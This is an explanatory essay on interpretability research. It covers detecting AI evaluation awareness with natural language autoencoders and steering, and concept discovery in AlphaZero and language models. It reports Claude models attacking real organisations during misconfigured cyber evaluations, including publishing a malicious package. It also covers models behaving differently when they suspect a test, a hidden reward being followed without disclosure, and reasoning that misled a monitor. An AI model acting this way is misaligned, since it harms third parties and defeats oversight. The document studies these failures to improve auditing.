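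The symbol is an imperfect label too. On the two sets of agent tasks most like the payments agent's work, the model used it in at most 6.3% of runs, even when told in the prompt that it was being evaluated. A detector could therefore identify the representation correctly and still get a low score.

### Turning an activation into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained pairs of models, called Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs), to describe activations and rebuild them. NLAs can reveal evaluation awareness without anyone probing for it.

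1. Run the model under study on a large body of text and save its activations at one layer. Scale each activation h to length one.
2. Give h to the *activation verbalizer*, a copy of the model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token, whose numbers the researchers replace with a scaled-up h. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs.
3. Give only this text to the *activation reconstructor*, another copy of the model that ends at the layer h came from. It produces ĥ, an estimate of the original activation.
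4. Calculate the squared error, |h − ĥ|².
5. Update both copies. The reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised training, with h as the right answer. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a small error.

Researchers track progress with the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error / average squared distance of activations from their mean)

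If the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 0.8 and the average squared error is 0.24, the score is 1 − 0.24/0.8, or 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, because the error only measures the difference between two lists of numbers. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score improved.

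The descriptions stay readable mainly because the researchers train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text before the joint training. The prompt for these summaries asks Opus to imagine what a language model reading the text "must be 'thinking about'", so even the starting examples are one model's guesses about another. During the joint training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from changing its writing too much.

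The finished descriptions seem to convey information through their ordinary meaning. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, which would be surprising if the two copies relied on a hidden code.

But descriptions often include false details. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this by comparing claims with the text the model had read. They could not check a claim such as "the model suspects a test" this way, because no text records what the model represents.

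The researchers could, however, test whether some descriptions captured something the model used. In one example, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, rebuilt the activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when steered with a random vector.

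### What Claude Opus 4.6 left unstated

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In a blackmail test like the one given to Sonnet 4.5, the model did not blackmail the engineer who planned to replace it, and it never mentioned a test in its reasoning. The NLA's description of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this was by generating descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript. Another model flagged the transcript if any of these descriptions referred to a test. This method flagged 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It also flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of whether the model takes destructive actions such as deleting files, although the model never mentioned being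 tested there. The rate was below 1% on real conversations whose users had agreed to share them. It exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

Because any one of 50 tokens can cause a transcript to be flagged, even a low rate of false alarms per token matters. If one description in a thousand wrongly referred to a test, independently of the others, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The low rate on real conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than this in ordinary text, though they could be more common in text that resembles an exam.

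Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed when that representation should change. The measure differed between evaluations and real conversations. They also steered the model with a vector for being tested. Adding the vector raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

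As another check, they had Claude rewrite test questions to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

These checks make the measure credible for comparing evaluations, but they don't show that it is accurate for any particular transcript. When the researchers add a vector for being tested, they put the concept in the activation themselves, so the verbalizer's response doesn't prove that it was there before. The verbalizer might also infer from an exam-like activation that the text comes from a benchmark, even if the original model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely because the verbalizer receives only one activation, not the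 whole transcript.

The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the model expressed awareness in more transcripts than the measure flagged. A sample of fifty random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long answer, and even the descriptions of tokens next to such remarks did not mention a test.

### An automated audit and a different decoder

In the automated audit, an AI agent investigated a deliberately misaligned model that had odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. To win, the agent had to discover that the model knew these habits exploited errors in reward models. Without access to training data, the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

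The tool helped, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. The descriptions helped the agent connect the habits to their common cause more than they helped it find new habits. The choice of layer also mattered, and an auditor who didn't know the answer might easily read the wrong one. Descriptions from just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits.

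*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tool with a different training target. An encoder measures a Llama model's activations along 32,768 learned directions and keeps only the 16 strongest at each token. A second model, the decoder, receives these concepts and a question, but not the original activations. The researchers first trained the pair to predict how a passage of text continues, then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the Llama model assumed about its user. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions.

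People can trace the decoder's answer to a short list of concepts, but they can't tell which part of an activation led an NLA to write a particular sentence. When the Llama model refused a harmful request, it typically gave the user's safety as the reason, but the decoder's answer was legal liability, and concepts labelled as related to liability were active. The labels can still be hard to interpret. When the decoder was used to examine whether the model assumed its user was male, the relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The question can also lead the decoder to give an answer that is merely plausible. NLAs avoid this problem because they aren't asked questions.

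An explanation can still be false even if the system giving it was trained to predict text or rebuild activations. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay about the method, suggests training such systems to make claims that people can test, or rewarding them for how well people do when using the systems' answers.

### Steering against the concept

Researchers have steered models away from the concept of being tested and measured how their behaviour changes, because finding that a model represents a test doesn't show how it would behave if it didn't. Abdelnabi and Salem did this with several reasoning models in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* (2025), and the effect on safety varied in size and direction between models.

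The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic used steering to suppress features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become more prominent during alignment training. Suppressing a feature for "fake or suspicious content" made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more, as one would expect if it had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

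The effect was smaller in Claude Opus 4.6. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports "modest increases" in misuse and in cooperation with harmful system prompts, and limited effects on other evaluations. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing evaluation awareness did not increase self-preserving choices in either model tested.

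A result like the last one could mean either that the model's awareness of being tested did not affect its choices, or that steering failed to remove that awareness. The model trained to write § shows how incomplete steering can be. This table gives the percentage of its answers that contained the symbol.

| Dataset | No steering | Steered towards ordinary use | Prompt states that this is not an evaluation |
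|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 90.6 | 0.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 79.1 | 0.5 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Donnelly and colleagues steered with the most effective direction they could find that didn't damage performance. This removed nearly all of the symbols on harmful requests but left most of them on exam questions. The same direction detected awareness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.485, so a direction can change behaviour without being useful for detecting the concept.

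Changing what a model writes about tests may not be enough either. Donnelly and colleagues cite two studies that inserted or removed such remarks. One found that this changed the rate of covert misconduct, while the other found at most small effects on the answers of open models. Work by Goodfire and the AI Security Institute, summarised by Bharadwaj, found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

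### Mistaking the real internet for a test

In those studies, recognising a test mostly made models look safer than they might otherwise be. A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

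When Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, in July 2026, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, so that its target would install it. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called all this a simulation. At one point it took PyPI's protection against bots as a sign that it was on the real internet, but it dropped that idea one step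 later.

Mythos 5 was able to recognise the evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. Something about the preceding context had changed how it interpreted the same evidence.

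Anthropic then replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to the package, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11% without the added evidence, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without it. When a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never made the planned upload, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

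These replays make it doubtful that the model attacked simply because it believed it was in a simulation, since what it wrote about the simulation changed greatly while its conduct stayed the same. NLA descriptions gave some evidence that the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. Of 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning, 44 (19%) had NLA descriptions that treated it as real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the descriptions can be false.

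In another incident, an unreleased research model's behaviour depended more on whether it believed the situation was real. The model stopped attacking after it recognised the name of a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point. When Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the situation was real, the model stopped every time, and when the sentence said it was a simulation, the model never stopped.

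Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway. It assumed it had permission because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise. In the replays, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%), but adding a banner forbidding access reduced it to 23%. Similar incidents can therefore depend on different concepts, and monitoring for "this is a simulation" would not explain this one.

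Mythos 5's written claims that it was in a simulation also misled an AI monitor. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it read the reasoning along with them, but about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning. An agent's explanation can make a reviewer less accurate even if the agent is not trying to deceive anyone.

### Unobserved conduct or a new condition?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team sees steering as a way to keep tests useful when models would otherwise recognise them. Researchers at the company argue that making tests more realistic will probably stop working as models improve, and that steering has different weaknesses. But a steered model taking a test is in a different situation from an unsteered model doing real work.

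Suppose the payments agent skips a slow safety check in 2% of ordinary tests, 10% of tests with evaluation awareness suppressed, and 25% of real jobs. The difference between tests and real jobs then has two parts:

25% − 2% = (10% − 2%) + (25% − 10%)

The first part, 8 points, is the effect of the steering. The other 15 points come from other differences between the test and real jobs, such as longer files, vaguer instructions and tighter deadlines. Steering can't reveal the effect of these differences because the agent is still working on the test.

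Steering that suppresses the model's suspicion of being tested could also make the model look more dangerous than it is in use. The Opus 4.6 system card raises the possibility that the model recognises misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, the same suspicion would help it refuse a real criminal. Researchers could investigate this by applying the same steering to real malicious requests. If the model became more cooperative there too, the vector would be removing a protection the model normally has.

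Changing the test itself avoids some of these problems. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that open models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked, and that removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated this awareness. If plausible tasks and steering changed behaviour in the same way, that would be better evidence than either result alone, because the two methods are unlikely to fail in the same way.

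The payments company could also test the steering on old jobs whose faults are now known. If the agent reproduced the original fault rate when steered, but not when unsteered or steered with equal strength in a random direction, the company would have some reason to trust steering on similar jobs.

Even perfectly suppressing the concept of being tested would not always make a test match real use, because a deployed model can wrongly represent its situation as a test. When Anthropic rebuilt the capture-the-flag incidents as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In every such run, the models had written that the situation was fake in some way, which was true this time. The simulation cannot show whether they would make the same judgement on the real internet. Suppressing the concept would remove the mistake that Anthropic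 needs to measure.

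## Concepts that humans do not have

People had the concepts of truth, desperation and being tested long before language models existed, so researchers knew what to look for in a network. The payments agent may also have learned concepts that nobody has thought of. It has read far more code than any engineer, and it might compute a property that helps predict which programs are likely to fail under heavy load but matches nothing engineers are taught.

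Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, define a *machine concept* as a property whose value for any input is given by some function of the machine. "The model would refuse this request" is a machine concept, and so is "neuron 1383 fires". Anyone can understand a refusal, but the neuron may correspond to nothing that people think about. A machine concept can lack a human counterpart in three ways:

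- An *unnamed* concept is one that people can grasp but have no word for. English has no word for the Dutch *gezellig*, as Schut (2025) notes in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, though "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth" give some idea of it.
- An *unlearned* concept is one that no person has acquired yet, though somebody could.
- An *unlearnable* concept is one that no person could acquire, perhaps because applying it takes more calculation than a human brain can do.

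When people don't understand a concept that a model uses, it is hard to tell whether they could learn it. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised the champion Lee Sedol with its 37th move in the second game of their match. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that the move may reflect a general concept that people do not yet understand. People might be unable to learn the concept, or nobody may have found a good way to teach it.

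### Why human labels are not enough

A probe is trained on labelled examples, and people cannot label examples of a concept they do not have. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. The probes would have worked just as well if AlphaZero had also learned many concepts unknown to people.

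A probe can hide a machine concept by matching it to the nearest human one. Suppose AlphaZero computes a property that agrees with the label "the king is safe" in 90% of positions. A probe for king safety could be 90% accurate by detecting that property. A researcher might then conclude that AlphaZero has a slightly unreliable concept of king safety, and never ask what it computes in the other 10%.

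Labels can also come from a model's own choices. When AlphaZero selects one line of play over another, a researcher can label the lines as chosen and rejected, then look for what distinguishes their activations.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero's choices

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans do not have. They used both parts of AlphaZero: a network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search, which follows promising moves and replies many steps ahead.

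1. They generated 1,308 games and compared two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart. They kept 3,974 positions where the versions preferred different moves and the choice affected the stronger version's evaluation.
2. They ran the search from each position and recorded the line it chose and several lines it rejected, which branched off at different moves. They ignored rejected lines that the search rated about as highly as the chosen one, because AlphaZero might have picked between them arbitrarily.
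3. They saved the network's activations at each step of every line.
4. They looked for a direction v along which the chosen line always scored at least as high as the rejected ones.

In symbols, the researchers made

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

as small as possible while requiring, for every step t and every rejected line j, that

v · (chosen activation at step t) ≥ v · (activation of line j at step t)

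Keeping the sum small pushes most of v's entries to zero, so the direction depends on only a few of the network's numbers. A vector of zeros would meet the requirement as written, so in practice the method needs another condition to exclude it, such as a minimum gap between the two sides. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

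Suppose at one step the chosen line's activation is (4, 2, 7) and two rejected lines have activations (1, 2, 8) and (3, 5, 7). The direction (1, 0, 0) meets the requirement because 4 is larger than both 1 and 3, but (0, 0, 1) fails because 7 is smaller than 8.

One of the layers they searched has 16,384 numbers, which means many directions could separate a few lines of play by accident. The researchers therefore tested the method on chess themes that people already know. In that layer, the directions they found met the requirement on 92% of unseen puzzles with the same theme. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that steering AlphaZero along the better directions could also help it solve such puzzles.

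### Keeping what is useful and new

Most candidate directions were useless for teaching, because they described only one position or an idea that every strong player knows. The researchers first tested whether another network could learn each concept. They looked for other positions where the same direction separated AlphaZero's chosen line from its rejected ones, and called these *prototypes*. The student was an earlier training version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. This selection removed 97.6% of the concepts.

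The lessons could be very efficient. After 50 passes through a few prototypes, students played the others as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of ordinary training. They also improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

To test for novelty, the researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games 7,857, even though the human positions themselves were slightly more varied. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the k main directions of each set:

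novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of candidates would pass both filters.

This score measures what people play, which may differ from what they know. According to the 2023 version, human players often choose safer or simpler moves because their time and energy are limited. A grandmaster might understand one of AlphaZero's ideas but avoid it in tournaments, and the score would then count a known idea as new.

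### Teaching four grandmasters

The students in the final test were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

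| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Solved before instruction | Solved after instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then brought it back to that square. In some continuations, this weakness made it worthwhile for White to trade the queen for two lesser pieces and a long-term advantage. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". Before instruction, the grandmaster had found none of AlphaZero's moves in the four puzzles for that concept, and afterwards found two of four.

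Chess players already knew how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, so the new part of this concept may be AlphaZero's choice of when to combine them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for the concept have in common. The concept still has no name, even if the grandmaster did learn it.

Another concept involved valuing space and active pieces over winning back lost material. Before instruction, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle based on this concept. In a later puzzle, the same player rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn. The researchers concluded that this player had not learned the concept.

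### How much the grandmasters' improvement proves

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average. But 13 whole-number changes with that split and average must have a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is less certain than it appears.

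The larger problem is that there was no control group, because nobody tested the grandmasters on concepts they had not been taught. Schut accepts that they may simply have learned to look for the kind of move a chess engine would consider. In the experiment with student networks, students trained on one concept's prototypes improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, which makes this explanation more plausible. The prototypes therefore seem to teach something general as well as the concept itself. But the grandmasters already work with engines all the time, so they may have had little left to learn about engines in general.

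The scoring may also have missed some learning, because in the last phase grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as a wrong answer.

A better experiment would teach concept A to half the players and concept B to the other half, then test everyone on both. If each group improved more on the concept it had studied, a general lesson about engines could not explain the difference. Until someone does this, the study is good evidence that a short session with AlphaZero's analysis can lead some of the world's best players to choose moves more like AlphaZero's, but weaker evidence that they learned the specific concepts. It also gives little information about unlearnable concepts, because the researchers had discarded those that another network could not learn.

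### Letting the model teach

AlphaZero could not explain its moves or answer the grandmasters' questions, but a language model might be able to. Kim and colleagues propose using the model as a tutor. Over a long conversation, it would work out what a person already knows, choose examples just beyond that, and set quizzes to find gaps. Honest reporting is harder when a network's concepts differ from people's, and tutoring would reduce that difference by teaching people new concepts.

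Teachers can judge a lesson by whether the student can apply it to new examples, and Kim and colleagues suggest the same test here. Let f be the function that defines the machine concept. The person sees a new input x, and perhaps the model's output y, and predicts the concept's value. The researcher then compares the prediction with f(x, y):

understanding = predictions that match f(x, y) / all predictions

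For example, the concept might be "the model would rate this answer highly". During the conversation, a person might learn that the model gives higher ratings to answers with flowery language, and then try to predict its ratings of new answers.

Suppose the model rates 80 of 100 answers highly. Someone who always predicts a high rating scores 80% without understanding anything, so the researcher should compare scores from before and after the lesson. People can also learn a rival concept that predicts the same ratings. If the flowery answers are also the longest, someone who has learned "the model likes long answers" will score as well as someone who has learned "the model likes flowery answers". The test needs short flowery answers and long plain ones to distinguish the two concepts.

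The test takes its right answers from f, not from the tutor's explanation, so if the model describes its concept wrongly, people who believe it will make bad predictions. But this only works if researchers can compute f. Where they can't, Kim and colleagues would measure results instead, such as whether a chess player's rating rises.

Kim and colleagues also list several weaknesses of the approach. A model may be unable to explain why it behaves as it does, just as fluent speakers often can't state the rules of their grammar. The method depends on a cooperative model, so they recommend other tools for detecting deception. The method is also hard to evaluate, because each person's answers change the lesson. The tutor they describe for superhuman chess is still hypothetical, so the AlphaZero experiment remains the closest test of the idea with human students.

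### New words for machine concepts

A tutor and a student also need a way to refer to a concept that has no name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people should coin new words for machine concepts, partly so that they don't assume a concept is familiar. In 2017, OpenAI called one unit in a network a "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether text was positive or negative. A new name would make researchers more likely to ask how the unit's concept differs from what people mean by sentiment.

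Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need short words to combine ideas and discuss them efficiently, even if a long enough description in ordinary language could express any concept. This is a good argument for naming concepts that lack names, but a name does not teach anyone a concept they have not learned. Hewitt and colleagues agree that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

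They also tried to create such words by adding a new word to a language model's vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. Everything else stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

To capture a Gemma model's own idea of a good answer, researchers had it write several answers to each question and score them. They then trained a new word on requests for a "good" answer in Gemma's sense, using the highest-scoring answer as the example to follow and the lowest-scoring one as the example to avoid. When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma gave them an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" good. The gap is modest, but the word did reveal part of Gemma's idea of a bad answer. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was not good in this sense, Gemma refused, and it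 often gave refusals its lowest scores.

#### When a word means something only to machines

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went further by asking a small Gemma model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones, and measured how far each word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

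share of gap closed = (result with the word − usual result) / (training examples − usual result)

The words closed 92% of the gap on average. In a check they call *plug-in evaluation*, the researchers then replaced each word with a description that a second model wrote from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap, so they captured much of what the words did. The first synonym that Gemma offered closed only 25%.

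Some of the synonyms were strange. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "answer in one sentence". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed 65% of the gap between its usual length and the training examples' average of 1.2 sentences. The same word cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

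A person asked for "a lack answer" would probably be puzzled, so plug-in evaluation can show that a description changes a model's behaviour without showing that people understand it. A language model might also learn easily from a lesson that would baffle a person. This is a reason for caution about using models as stand-ins for human students, which Kim and colleagues suggest as a cheap way to develop their method.

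Researchers chose most of the concepts in these experiments, so the words mainly taught the model human ideas. One exception was a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it assigns a reference answer. A machine defines that property, and people have no ready description of it. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. The word transferred a concept from one machine to another, but the researchers did not test whether people could learn to recognise those answers.

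### Without a win to check against

Schut and colleagues could treat AlphaZero's move as the right answer because AlphaZero plays better than any person. Anyone who doubts a move can play the position out many times and count the wins. So players can find out that a concept works before they understand it, which gives them a good reason to learn it.

The payments engineers have no such result to count. Suppose the agent teaches them its concept of safe code, and their accuracy at predicting its verdicts on new files rises from 50% to 90%. They have probably learned the agent's concept, but the concept may be wrong. If the concept is actually "reviewers will accept this code", the engineers have learned to make the same mistakes as the agent. Their agreement would then make the agent seem more reliable without giving new evidence that its code is safe.

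People can sometimes judge a concept's effects without understanding the concept. Checking programs confirmed the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone understood its argument, and a medical trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows how. When people cannot tell whether an action's result is good, understanding the concepts behind the action would be valuable. But even engineers who understood the agent's concept perfectly would need evidence that code with that property is safe.

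Even if nobody can interpret a direction, the engineers could remove it while the agent redoes old jobs whose faults are now known, and see whether the agent makes more or fewer mistakes. They could also adapt the novelty score to look for directions that are prominent while the agent writes the new code but were absent during those old jobs. Such a direction might only reflect an unfamiliar software library, but the engineers could still use it to decide which parts of the 40,000 lines to read first, because the agent's record is least informative about those parts.
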